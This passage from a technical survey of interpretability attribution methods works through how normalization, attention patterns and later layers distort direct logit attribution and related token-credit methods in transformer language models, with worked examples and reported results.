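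$$\text{logit}_w = \frac{\tilde u \cdot x}{\sigma(x)} + u_w \cdot \beta.$$

The same rewriting works for normalization inside the network. A matrix $W$ that reads a normalized vector becomes $W\,\text{diag}(\gamma)$, and $W\beta$ becomes a bias.

After folding, the gain and the mean subtraction no longer need separate treatment, and the normalization bias is a constant that belongs to no component. But the division by $\sigma(x)$ remains. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* that the model must perform this division on every input, and that each component affects almost every downstream component through it.

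### A component that scores zero and still changes the logit

Suppose the final residual vector is $(3, 4)$, the vector from the previous section, and is the sum of two components, $a = (3, 0)$ and $b = (0, 4)$. The unembedding vector is $u = (1, 0)$. For simplicity, the normalization divides by the vector's length, which differs from RMSNorm only by a constant factor. The sum has length 5, so the logit is $3/5 = 0.6$.

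With the length frozen at 5, $a$ scores 0.6 and $b$ scores 0. But if we remove $b$, the vector becomes $(3, 0)$, its length falls to 3, and the logit rises to 1. So $b$ was lowering the logit by 0.4.

| Component | DLA | Gradient × input | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0.6 | 0.384 | 0.6 |
| $b$ | 0 | −0.384 | −0.4 |
| Sum | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |

The ordinary gradient includes the influence of $b$ on the length, and its score for $b$ is close to the effect of removing $b$. However, it understates the effect of $a$, and its scores again sum to zero.

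We can calculate the error of DLA for any component. Let $\ell$ be the logit without the constant bias term, $s$ the component's score, and $\rho$ the normalization scale before removal divided by the scale after it. The other components contributed $\ell - s$, and after removal the model multiplies that amount by $\rho$. The direct effect is therefore

$$\ell - \rho(\ell - s) = s - (\rho - 1)(\ell - s).$$

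For $b$, $\rho = 5/3$ and the formula gives $0 - \tfrac{2}{3} \cdot 0.6 = -0.4$.

The error is thus proportional to what the other components contributed. A component that barely changes the scale can still have a badly wrong score if the rest of the logit is large. For example, if a component scores 0.1 out of a logit of 10.1 and increases the scale by 1 percent, its direct effect is $0.1 - 0.01 \cdot 10 = 0$.

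The size of the error also depends on whether we explain one logit or the difference between two. Adding the same vector to every token's unembedding leaves all probabilities unchanged, but it changes $\ell - s$ and therefore the error for a single logit. The added vector cancels in the difference between two logits, so the error for the difference stays the same.

### The size of the error in GPT-2

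Baroni and colleagues measured how far DLA is from the direct effect in GPT-2 Small, using 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens from a filtered version of the Pile, a large public text collection. To find the direct effect, they subtracted each attention head's output from the final residual vector, applied the final LayerNorm again, and recorded the change in the logit of the correct next token. Their error measure is the average absolute difference between the DLA score and the direct effect, divided by the average absolute direct effect.

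| Version of GPT-2 Small | Error of DLA | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.07% | 29.92–66.10% |
| Fine-tuned, LayerNorm kept | 57.85% | 38.52–74.52% |
| Fine-tuned, LayerNorm removed | 0.00% | 0.00–0.00% |

The error in the third row must be zero, because $\rho = 1$ and the error term disappears when the divisor is the same on every input. The zero therefore confirms that the code is correct. The intervals in the first two rows overlap too much to conclude that fine-tuning made DLA less accurate.

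The figure for the original model is the informative one because it means a typical head's score is off by about half the size of a typical effect. But it covers only attention heads in one small model and the raw logit of one token. The same test on logit differences could give a quite different percentage.

In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) deleted one sentence at a time from reading-comprehension prompts with yes-or-no answers and measured the change in the log-odds, which equal the difference between two logits. They split each change into a direct part, computed with the old normalization scale, and a part due to the new scale. In open Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, the part due to the scale was 6.0 to 16.2 percent as large as the direct part, and it opposed the direct part in about half of the cases. These percentages aren't comparable with the 49 percent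 for single heads, because deleting a sentence changes every component at once, but they suggest that the scale can have a fairly small effect on logit differences.

### Taking LayerNorm out of a trained model

To make the models without LayerNorm, Baroni and colleagues replaced the standard deviation in each normalization layer with a fixed number, the average standard deviation over the tokens in a batch. They kept the mean subtraction, gain and bias, which are linear. Changing all the layers at once irreparably damaged the model, so they changed one at a time and fine-tuned the model between changes.

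The normalizations were replaced in stages, first those before each MLP layer, then those on the inputs to queries and keys, then those on the inputs to values, and finally the one before the unembedding. In GPT-2 Small, the first replacement came at step 20 and the last at step 104 of 300, with about 524,000 tokens per step. The whole run took 1.5 GPU hours. GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, took 800 steps and 26 GPU hours.

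A fixed divisor works only if the vectors it divides have similar lengths. In the original GPT-2 Medium, the vector at the first position grows from a length of about 500 to about 3,600, nearly ten times the length at other positions. The researchers therefore added a penalty to the training loss for differences in standard deviation between positions. An earlier version of the procedure, without this penalty, worked on GPT-2 Small but not on larger models.

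The table gives the cost in cross-entropy loss, the average negative log-probability of the correct next token, on the filtered Pile:

| Model | Original | LayerNorm removed | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.790 | 2.876 | 0.086 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.539 | 2.635 | 0.096 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.435 | 2.516 | 0.081 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.374 | 2.399 | 0.025 |

These increases are small, but longer fine-tuning did not close the gap to models that kept LayerNorm. The altered GPT-2 XL also failed severely on a few inputs. Its average loss on the unfiltered Pile was 130, against 2.44 for the original, and three of 10,000 sequences caused nearly all of the increase. They contained characters, such as tabs and form feeds, that never appeared in the fine-tuning data. Normalization limits the length of the final vector, and therefore the size of the logits. Without it, an unfamiliar input can produce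 logits of any size.

DLA gives exact direct effects in the altered models, but these are different networks from the originals. The first-position vector in the altered GPT-2 Medium keeps a length of roughly 300 to 500 throughout. The share of attention heads that direct at least 30 percent of their attention to the first token fell from 55.3 to 45.3 percent. Baroni and colleagues advise caution in using the altered models as substitutes for the originals.

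### Neurons that act through the scale

Some neurons in trained models behave much like component $b$ in the example. Researchers call them confidence neurons or entropy neurons. They sit in the last MLP layer and have large output vectors, yet they raise or lower all logits by nearly the same amount. To find them, Baroni and colleagues ranked neurons by

$$\frac{\lVert w_k \rVert}{\text{Var}_t\!\left(\dfrac{u_t \cdot w_k}{\lVert u_t \rVert\,\lVert w_k \rVert}\right)},$$

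where the variance is over all tokens $t$ in the vocabulary. A high value means that the neuron writes a long vector that hardly distinguishes between tokens.

Such a neuron affects the prediction by lengthening the residual vector. The normalization then divides every component's contribution by a larger number, which brings the logits closer together and makes the model less confident. Suppose the neuron increases the scale by 2 percent and the top token's logit is 5 higher than its competitor's. If we switch the neuron off, the gap grows to 5.1. The tokens keep their order, but the probabilities become more concentrated. DLA gives the neuron a score near zero for every logit difference because the entire effect comes from the change in scale, and DLA holds the scale fixed.

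Baroni and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 Medium by replacing each of the top three confidence neurons' activations with its average. In the original model, each replacement raised the loss. Replacing all three at once lowered the entropy of the predictions, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, by more than 3 percent, while the loss changed by only about 0.1 percent. In the model without LayerNorm, the same three neurons still had long output vectors, but replacing their activations had no measurable effect. Replacing the top three in GPT-2 XL did not produce the same pattern.

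Models without LayerNorm were also overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53 without LayerNorm. The loss of working confidence neurons explains only part of the change in behaviour. Disabling the top three confidence neurons in a fine-tuned GPT-2 Small that still had LayerNorm made its entropy match that of the version without LayerNorm, but the two models' losses still differed by about 0.06.

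### Freezing the scale in a patching estimate

The gradient in attribution patching also passes through normalization layers, and we can either differentiate the scale or freeze it. Kramár and colleagues report that the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda recommends freezing it, particularly for large components such as whole residual vectors. He reasons that the original vector and its replacement probably have similar lengths but may point in quite different directions.

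The algebra supports this. Let $x$ be the original final vector and $x'$ its replacement, with logits $\ell$ and $\ell'$ and scales $r$ and $r'$. The frozen estimate of the change is $\tilde u \cdot (x' - x)/r$, and it falls short of the true change by

$$\ell'\left(1 - \frac{r'}{r}\right).$$

If the two vectors have the same length, the frozen estimate is exact, whatever their directions. In that case, the ordinary gradient overestimates the change by $\ell(1 - \cos\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the vectors.

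The same formula shows that the frozen estimate misses part of the change in the logit when the replacement changes the length of the vector and the new logit is not close to zero. The table shows both estimates for the vector $(3, 4)$ from the earlier example.

| New vector | True change in logit | Scale frozen | Ordinary gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(5, 0)$, same length | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.64 |
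| $(3, 0)$, $b$ removed | +0.4 | 0 | +0.384 |
| $(0, 4)$, $a$ removed | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.384 |
| $(6, 8)$, everything doubled | 0 | +0.6 | 0 |

For very small changes, the ordinary gradient is safer because it is correct to first order, while the frozen version may not be. Freezing the scale would also hide the effect of confidence neurons, which influence the prediction almost entirely through it. So it makes sense to freeze the scale when replacing a whole residual vector, and to differentiate through it when looking for small components that may act through the scale. Kramár and colleagues also expect freezing to help most with residual vectors, but they left testing this to future work.

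Baroni and colleagues tested the related idea that removing LayerNorm should improve attribution patching's estimates, since Nanda had called it "a particularly thorny nonlinearity" for the method. The test used 480 prompts like "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Jessica". At each layer, they compared the estimates with the results of actually patching the residual stream, where attribution patching is known to do badly.

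Removing LayerNorm did not improve the estimates relative to a fine-tuned model that kept it. The average improvement across layers was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082, in units of a normalized logit difference. Baroni and colleagues conclude that most of the error probably comes from other nonlinearities. This evidence about freezing is indirect, since removing LayerNorm changes the model as well as the estimate, and it covers only one task in one small model. But if the normalization scale had been the main source of error, the estimates should have become more accurate.

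### What later layers do with a component's output

Even an exact direct effect leaves out the response of later layers, which can cancel a component's output or make up for its absence, as in the toy model of McGrath and colleagues. DLA does not distinguish these cases. Suppose the normalization scale is fixed at 1, a head adds 5 to a token's logit, and a later layer adds −4, so the logit is 1. DLA gives the two components scores of 5 and −4 in each of the following networks, where $h$ is the head's contribution.

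| What the later layer adds | Logit with the head | Logit without the head | Total effect of the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4, whatever the head does | 1 | −4 | 5 |
| $-0.8h$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $1 - h$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the second network, the later layer erases most of what the head wrote. A trained network might do this to free up space in the residual stream once other layers have used the information. The layer's score of −4 comes only from removing the head's output, but we might misread it as evidence against the token. In the third network, the later layer compensates when the head is absent and keeps the logit at 1.

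To tell these networks apart, we have to remove the head, run the later layer again and see how its score changes. With the scale fixed, the total effect of a component $c$ is

$$s_c + \sum_{k \text{ later}} \left(s_k - s_k^{\text{without } c}\right),$$

where $s_k$ is the score of component $k$. In the second network this gives $5 + (-4 - 0) = 1$, and in the third $5 + (-4 - 1) = 0$. DLA supplies only the first term.

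The final normalization can also make up for part of the loss. If the remaining contributions favour the same token and the removal reduces the scale, the smaller scale raises the logit by the $(\rho - 1)(\ell - s)$ term in the earlier formula.

Kramár and colleagues measured the ratio of direct to total effect in Pythia-12B, an open language model, on a prompt that asks which country Barcelona is in. Three important neurons that attribution patching had badly underestimated had ratios of 5.35, 12.2 and 0. If the direct and total effects had the same sign, later layers cancelled about 81 percent of the first neuron's direct effect and 92 percent of the second's. The third neuron's whole effect went through later layers. The median ratio was 0.77 among neurons with any direct path to the output and 0 among all neurons, including those at earlier positions.

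To find neurons that attribution patching misses because of such cancellation, Kramár and colleagues block the gradient through one layer at a time, compute an estimate each time, and average the absolute values. If the cancellation depends on a particular layer, the neuron shows up in the estimate that leaves out that layer. The method needs one backward pass per layer.

Researchers disagree about how much the direct effect matters. McGrath and colleagues argue that ablation can understate what a component contributes to the output. They see the direct effect as useful because it describes the original run, before other components respond to the ablation. In reply, Kramár and colleagues question whether we need to search for components with large direct effects. A direct effect is easy to compute for every component, but it misses components that matter only because later ones use their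 output. We need the direct effect to describe how the observed logit came about, and the total effect to predict the result of disabling a component.

### Finding retrieval heads with direct scores

The search for retrieval heads is a good test of how useful direct scores are in practice. These attention heads find a relevant passage in a long prompt and bring its information to the position of the prediction. Gema and colleagues looked for heads that do this even when the answer shares no words with the passage. A head's score is the sum of its contributions to the correct answer from positions inside the passage, minus its contributions from positions outside it, adjusted for length. Scoring every head takes only one forward pass per prompt.

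Their score leaves out the final normalization altogether. For source position $j$ it is $A_{ij}\,(u_w \cdot W_O v_j)$, without the division by $r$. Gema and colleagues discuss three sources of error:

- Leaving out the final normalization changes the size of the scores. They argue that it does not change the ranking of heads at a given prediction. This is true of the division by $r$, but the gain $\gamma$ weights each coordinate differently, so ignoring it could change the ranking unless the gain is already folded into $u_w$. They also average over many predictions, and those with large residual vectors may then count for more.
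- Later attention heads can amplify or cancel what a head wrote. The direct score may therefore be too small, or even have the wrong sign.
- Later MLP layers can turn an output that initially has nothing to do with the answer into one that supports it. The direct score then misses the head.

They think a learned linear map can correct the first two errors, since both are linear in the head's output as long as the normalization scale and later attention patterns stay fixed. They tried a tuned lens, a map trained to predict the model's final output from the residual stream at an earlier layer. With this lens, most high-scoring heads in Google's Gemma-3-27B were again in layers 35 to 60, but two heads in layer 11 that the direct score had missed also scored high.

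The direct score worked well for choosing a group of heads. Gema and colleagues disabled the 50 highest-scoring heads in Qwen3-8B by replacing their queries with averages. On questions whose wording does not match the passage, the model's score for overlap with the correct answer fell from 0.401 to 0. Disabling the 50 heads that the best attention-based baseline chose lowered it only to 0.292, and disabling random heads made little difference.

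The direct method outperformed a control in Qwen3-8B but not in Gemma-3-27B. The control made the same comparison between passage and non-passage positions but used only attention weights. In Qwen3-8B, disabling the control's top 50 heads left a score of 0.148. In Gemma-3-27B, disabling the control's top 20 heads lowered the score to 0.118, while disabling the direct method's top 20 left it at 0.369. Correcting the direct score with the tuned lens did not fully explain this reversal.

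The direct score was much less successful at identifying individual heads. Gema and colleagues ran two models on prompts with the relevant passage missing or scrambled, replaced one head's activation at a time with its value from a run with the passage intact, and measured how far the answer recovered. Of the 10 heads with the largest effects, only 2 in Qwen3-8B and 3 in Gemma-3-12B were also among the 10 with the highest direct scores. Two random lists of ten heads from a model this size would usually share none, so the methods agree more than chance would predict, but not enough for one to replace the other.

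Some of the disagreement in Gemma-3-12B concerned heads in the first layer, which had high direct scores but little effect when patched. Later layers may erase what these heads write, which would make their direct scores misleading. Alternatively, other heads may supply the same information, so restoring a single head changes little even though the group matters. Gema and colleagues could not determine which explanation is right. They recommend interpreting the top-scoring heads as important as a group rather than individually. Checking every head separately takes one extra forward pass per head and prompt, roughly a hundred times the compute needed for the direct score.

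## Freezing the attention pattern

When a head's attention weights are frozen, its output is an exact sum over source positions, because the value and output matrices are linear. Each term is a weight times a transformed value, $A_{ij}\, W_O v_j$. A large weight does not guarantee a large contribution, as in the example of the two heads that read "Eiffel Tower". Researchers studying models like BERT nevertheless often used the weights alone to measure how much one token contributes to another.

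### Adding the residual connection and LayerNorm

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, extended the sum to the whole attention block. In BERT, a position can read from later positions as well as earlier ones, and the model applies LayerNorm after adding the heads' outputs to the residual vector. Let $y$ be the vector that enters LayerNorm, and let $f^h(x_j)$ be the transformed value vector of head $h$. Let $g$ be the linear map that remains of LayerNorm when its scale is frozen at $\sigma(y)$. The block's output at position $i$ is then

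$$\sum_{j \ne i} g\Big(\sum_h A^h_{ij} f^h(x_j)\Big) + \Big[g\Big(\sum_h A^h_{ii} f^h(x_i)\Big) + g(x_i)\Big] + \beta.$$

The sum over $j \ne i$ is the contribution from other tokens. The bracket is the contribution from the token's own vector, through the head's attention to its own position and through the residual connection. To compare them, Kobayashi and colleagues divided the length of the first vector by the sum of the two lengths. The table gives this mixing ratio averaged over 992 Wikipedia passages.

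| What the analysis takes into account | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Weights times transformed vectors | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Attention weights, with the residual connection assumed to count for half | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Weights times transformed vectors, plus the actual residual vector | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| The same, plus LayerNorm | 18.8% | 16.2% |

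A BERT layer draws much less of each vector from other tokens than attention weights alone suggest. Judged by those weights, the share from other tokens is nearly total, but they leave out the residual vector, which is much longer than what the heads add. With the residual vector included, the share varies widely, from 1.3 to 61.3 percent in BERT-base, and averages 37 percent in the very small BERT-tiny but 15 percent in BERT-large.

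The vectors in this decomposition add up to the output, but their lengths do not add up to the output's length, so the ratio is not a share of the output. A context part of a given length produces the same ratio whether it points with or against the token's own part. Small ratios can also compound across layers. If each of BERT-base's 12 layers kept 81.2 percent of a vector, about 8 percent would remain at the end. This calculation is crude because it ignores the MLP layers and assumes that lengths multiply, but it suggests that a low ratio in each layer is compatible with a lot of mixing overall.

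Kobayashi and colleagues think the low ratios may explain why other researchers could discard a model's learned attention patterns with little harm to its performance. That is plausible, but a decomposition that holds the pattern fixed cannot measure the effect of changing it.

### The choice of position gets no credit

Suppose a head reads from two positions with weights 0.9 and 0.1, and the values there would add 2 and −1 to a logit at full weight. With the weights frozen, the positions contribute $0.9 \cdot 2 = 1.8$ and $0.1 \cdot (-1) = -0.1$, for a total output of 1.7. The weights come from match scores that differ by $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$. If we equalize the scores, both weights become 0.5 and the output falls to 0.5. The query and keys were therefore responsible for a change of 1.2, but the sum has no term for them.

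Now suppose both values are 2. Equalizing the scores doesn't change the output, because the softmax moves weight to a position with the same value.

| What we change | Output with values 2 and −1 | Output with values 2 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.7 | 2 |
| Equalize the scores | 0.5 | 2 |
| Set the first value to 0 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| Hide the first position from the head | −1 | 2 |

Setting the first value to zero lowers the output by exactly the frozen contribution, 1.8, in both columns. Hiding the position altogether has a different effect because it also removes the key, which sends all the attention weight to the other position. This lowers the output by 2.7 in the left column and leaves it unchanged in the right.

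Differentiating through the softmax gives the scores some credit. Let $z$ be the logit, $s_j$ the score of position $j$, and $g_j$ the derivative of the logit with respect to the weight $A_j$. Then

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial s_j} = A_j\Big(g_j - \sum_k A_k g_k\Big).$$

With values 2 and −1, the derivative of the output with respect to the first position's score is $0.9 \cdot (2 - 1.7) = 0.27$. The estimated drop in the output from lowering that score by 2.2 is therefore about 0.59, roughly half of the true 1.2, because the softmax is flatter at a weight of 0.9 than at weights between 0.9 and 0.5. If both values are 2, the derivative is zero.

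### When another position takes over

*GIM* (Edin, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) calls this compensation attention self-repair, where a score strongly influences the output but perturbing it has little effect. It occurs when several positions with large weights have values that contribute similarly. In the paper's example, the weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and the values are 1, 1 and 0. Ablating either of the two large scores leaves the output at 1, while ablating both moves the weight to the third position and the output falls to 0. Gradients also miss the scores' influence, because the two terms in the bracket of the derivative above nearly cancel if $g_j$ is the same at every position with substantial weight.

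Edin and colleagues tested for this self-repair by ablating the two largest scores in a head's row, first separately and then together. In Llama-3.2 1B, the joint effect was consistently larger than the sum of the separate effects. They tested only rows where several positions contributed substantially, so the result does not show how common self-repair is across all heads and tokens.

Their method, GIM (gradient interaction modifications), runs the model normally but recomputes each softmax at a higher temperature during the backward pass. A temperature of $T$ divides every score by $T$, which evens out the weights. Suppose three positions have scores of 4, 4 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0. The normal derivative for the first score is 0.0045. At $T = 2$, the setting Edin and colleagues used, the third position's weight rises from 0.9 to 6.3 percent. Because that position holds a different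 value, its added weight increases the derivative to 0.015. In the example with two positions and values of 2 and 2, the derivative is zero at every temperature, which seems right because no attention pattern could have changed the output.

GIM also freezes the normalization scale and halves the gradient wherever two input-dependent quantities are multiplied together. The halving rule comes from AttnLRP, a relevance-propagation method.

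Edin and colleagues tested GIM on seven Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Six datasets covered question answering, fact verification, sentiment and hate speech. They replaced tokens with a space, starting from the highest-scoring one, and averaged the relative drop in the model's output, so a larger number means a better ranking. These are the results on FEVER, a fact-verification dataset:

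| Scores from | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.2 1B | Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen-2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Attention weights and LayerNorm scale frozen | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| AttnLRP | not tested | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| GIM | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.51 |

The frozen method, from Ali and colleagues, scored lower than plain gradient × input in two of the four models in this comparison. GIM scored best in most cases across the datasets and models, with AttnLRP close behind and sometimes ahead. When the methods scored internal representations instead of tokens, GIM did best in early layers and integrated gradients did slightly better in middle and late layers.

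It is less clear how much of this comes from the softmax change. Without it, freezing the normalization scale and halving the gradient at products still gave a substantial improvement in every model. Raising the temperature helped further in most of them, especially Gemma-2 2B and the Llama models, but sometimes made Qwen-2.5 1.5B worse. Edin and colleagues note that Qwen's gradients were about a hundred times larger than the other models', but they could not show that this was the cause. They also concede that the temperature affects the gradient in several ways, so better rankings do not prove that the improvement came from correcting for self-repair. They chose the temperature using Gemma-2 2B on two of the test datasets, including FEVER.

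Edin and colleagues argue that a redundant score deserves credit. They borrow Judea Pearl's firing squad example, in which two soldiers shoot a prisoner and both are responsible, even though either bullet alone would have killed him. On their view, a component that starts to contribute only after another is removed should get no credit, because it played no part in the original run. I think this rule is sensible for explaining what happened, but it does not predict the effect of a single removal. Their test suits the rule, because removing tokens cumulatively eventually removes the redundant ones together.

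### Splitting a score into pairs of features

Other methods explain the pattern itself. They start from the match score before the softmax, which is a product of two vectors that are each a sum:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{\hat x_i^\top W_{QK}\, \hat x_j}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K.$$

If $\hat x_i = \sum_a p_a$ and $\hat x_j = \sum_b r_b$, we can expand the score into one term $p_a^\top W_{QK}\, r_b/\sqrt{d_h}$ for every pair of pieces. With the normalization scale frozen, these terms add up to the score exactly. We attribute each term to a pair, so we do not have to divide it between the query side and the key side.

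Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic applied this with learned features as the pieces in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025). They trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at each layer. A sparse autoencoder is a network that approximates a vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The expansion also includes a bias and an error term for whatever the features fail to reproduce. The sum is therefore exact however poor the features are, but poor features leave more of the score in error terms that nobody can interpret.

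Anthropic's attribution graphs trace a prediction through learned features, but they freeze the attention patterns. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph had a strong edge from "Sally" features on the earlier token to the "Sally" logit. This edge shows what the heads moved, but not why they read from that token.

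The expansion provided an explanation, since its largest terms in the heads that carried the edge suggested a search for any name and a search for the name of an aunt or uncle. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt/uncle" features from the keys of these heads, but not the values, the model predicted generic aunt names instead. They had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10 percent of all heads, but on fewer than half as many when they froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads, which suggests that later heads otherwise compensate.

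Their other cases include:

- **Opposites.** Asked in French for the opposite of "petit", the model answers "grand". The relevant heads responded to "opposite" features on the query side, and weakening those features made the model produce synonyms of "petit".
- **Multiple choice.** For a question about the year World War II ended, heads at the answer position matched "correct answer" features on the tokens of the right option.
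- **Checking a statement.** Asked whether a banana is yellow, the model used one set of heads that attend when the colour fits the object and another that attend when it does not. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one on the query side flipped the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seemed to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

The interventions provide evidence for these examples beyond the size of the terms. But the examples are selected and come from one model, and Kamath and colleagues do not report how often the largest terms identify features that matter.

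### From an exact score to an attention weight

Dividing the score exactly into terms does not divide the attention weight. As with logits, adding the same amount to every score in a row leaves the softmax output unchanged. If a query bias matches something that all keys share, it might add 5 to the score of every position. It would then be the largest term for the position we are explaining, even though removing it would not change the attention pattern.

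Even when terms in the score favour the same position, their effects on its attention weight do not add. Suppose two features each add 2.2 to the score of one position, and its only competitor has a score of 0. The position's weight is then 0.988. Removing one feature lowers the weight to 0.9, a drop of about 0.09, while removing both lowers it to 0.5, a drop of about 0.49. Each feature contributes half of the score, but the two individual drops add up to little more than a third of the joint drop.

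Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not directly explain how positions compete for attention. It can compute the terms, including negative ones, for every position, but a person has to look through them to find out why the head did not attend elsewhere.

### Singular vectors and earlier components

We can also split queries and keys by the heads and MLP layers that wrote them. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, combined this with a singular value decomposition of the query–key matrix,

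$$W_{QK} = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top.$$

Apart from the factor $1/\sqrt{d_h}$, the score is the sum over $k$ of $\sigma_k(\hat x_i \cdot u_k)(v_k \cdot \hat x_j)$, where each term pairs a query-side direction $u_k$ with a key-side direction $v_k$. This decomposition helps only if a few terms dominate. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) reported from work on GPT-2 that attention scores are typically sparse in this basis. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) gives empirical and theoretical evidence that singular vectors tend to line up with the features a head uses if the model represents features linearly.

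Franco and Crovella's poster, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, handles competition by replacing the softmax with a linear measure called relative attention, which is a position's score minus the average score of the other positions. Amounts common to the whole row cancel, and the measure divides exactly among singular vectors and earlier components. The method then searches for the smallest set of directions, and the smallest set of components writing to them, that accounts for the total.

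If a position's weight exceeds its equal share of the attention, its relative attention is positive. The converse does not hold. With scores of 3, 5 and −8, the first position has a relative attention of 4.5 but a weight of only 0.12, less than its equal share of 1/3, because the very low third score lowers the average but barely changes the softmax weights of the other two positions.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, concluded that this linear stand-in had brought spurious components into the results. Their revised method, ACC++, works in four steps:

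1. Choose a head and a pair of positions with a high attention weight.
2. Split the residual vector into the outputs of earlier components, and project each output onto each singular direction. Every combination of component and direction is a candidate signal.
3. Compute what each candidate adds to every score in the row. These contributions sum exactly to the row of scores before the softmax.
4. Rank the candidates by their estimated effect on the actual attention weight, using integrated gradients. Remove them in that order, recomputing the softmax each time, until the weight falls below a threshold.

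The procedure runs once for the query side and once for the key side. Query and key biases, and the rotations that many models use to encode position, would normally prevent using one matrix per head. Franco and colleagues fold both into the token vectors, and the score remains exact as long as the query and key matrices have full column rank.

They compared the two versions on prompts like the one about Michael and Jessica in the previous section, a task that researchers call indirect object identification. The table gives the average size of the traced circuits, with components as nodes and signals as edges:

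| Model | Nodes, linear measure | Nodes, ACC++ | Edges, linear measure | Edges, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |

The smaller circuits still pass the test on the attention weight, which means many of the extra components were not needed to pass it. The test does not show that the attention mattered to the answer, so Franco and colleagues separately ablated some of the signals and found that this often had a measurable effect on the task. The threshold comes from a rule of thumb, and the method does not trace the outputs of MLP layers back to their causes.

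ACC++ also found a difference that freezing the attention pattern would hide. Head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 Small copies the correct name whether that name comes first or second in the opening clause. When it comes second, four earlier heads mark it as the second item of a pair, and head 9 attends to it because of that mark. When it comes first, head 9 relies on more general cues about sentence structure.

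### Passing credit through queries, keys and values

Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, use similar splits to trace a logit all the way back to the input tokens. Their library, Unpack, first divides a head's credit among source positions. At each source it follows three branches:

- The key branch holds the query fixed and splits the score among the components that wrote the source vector.
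- The query branch holds the source vector fixed and splits the same score among the components that wrote the query.
- The value branch splits what the head moved.

For a fixed query, the key-side terms add up to the score, and for a fixed key, the query-side terms do too. Because the score is a product of the two sides, counting both sets of terms in full would count it twice. Unpack avoids this by giving each branch a third of the credit. It also leaves out bias parameters, so the terms do not quite add up to the computed score in GPT-2, whose queries and keys have biases.

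The sum also becomes inexact when Chen and colleagues turn contributions into shares. If two components add 5 and −4 to a score, dividing by the total of 1 gives shares of 5 and −4, and repeating such steps would make the credits very large. In Unpack, the divisor is therefore at least 0.8 times the sum of the absolute contributions, which is 7.2 here. The shares become 0.69 and −0.56, so only 14 percent of the incoming credit passes on, and the final token scores need not sum to the logit.

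On 100 indirect-object prompts in GPT-2 Small, the correct name was the highest-scoring token on 21 percent of prompts in the best key-only version and on 97 percent when the query and value branches were added. A high score for the correct name could reflect copying, so Chen and colleagues also traced the logit of the wrong name, which appears twice in the prompt. Its first mention received 22.2 percent of the positive credit and its second received 7.3 percent. In control prompts without a repeated name, the token at the later position received 23.9 percent of the credit for its own logit. The second mention's low share fits earlier research on the task, which found that this mention triggers a mechanism that suppresses the repeated name.

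Chen and colleagues also tested the key-side scores by removing components from the input of later attention layers in five Pythia models. Within a layer, the rank correlation between a component's score and the damage that removing it did to the model's predictions averaged 0.72 to 0.86. This is evidence that the scores measure how strongly components influence later attention, but it does not test the final token credits, which also depend on the three-way split.

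That split is the same for every head and prompt and does not depend on the softmax. In the earlier example, where both values are 2, changing the scores cannot change the output, yet Unpack would still send two thirds of the credit through queries and keys.

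## Carrying each token's share through MLP layers to the output

Splitting a head's output by source position doesn't score the prompt's tokens, because the vector at each position can mix information from several tokens. To score tokens, we can record how much of the vector at each position came from each token and update that record layer by layer. Attention and normalization are easy once we freeze their weights and scales. The activation functions in the MLP layers are harder, and researchers have handled them in several ways.

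### The recursion

Write $x_{i \leftarrow k}$ for the part of position $i$'s vector that came from token $k$. The whole vector is

$$x_i = \sum_{k \le i} x_{i \leftarrow k} + b_i,$$

where $b_i$ collects everything that came from bias parameters. Before the first layer, $b_i$ is zero, $x_{i \leftarrow i}$ is the embedding of token $i$, and all other shares are zero. Each layer then updates the shares in four steps:

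1. Divide every share by the normalization scale of the whole vector $x_i$, and apply the gain and any mean subtraction. Call the result $n_{i \leftarrow k}$.
2. Add $\sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij} W^h_O W^h_V\, n_{j \leftarrow k}$ to $x_{i \leftarrow k}$. This moves token $k$'s share from position $j$ to position $i$.
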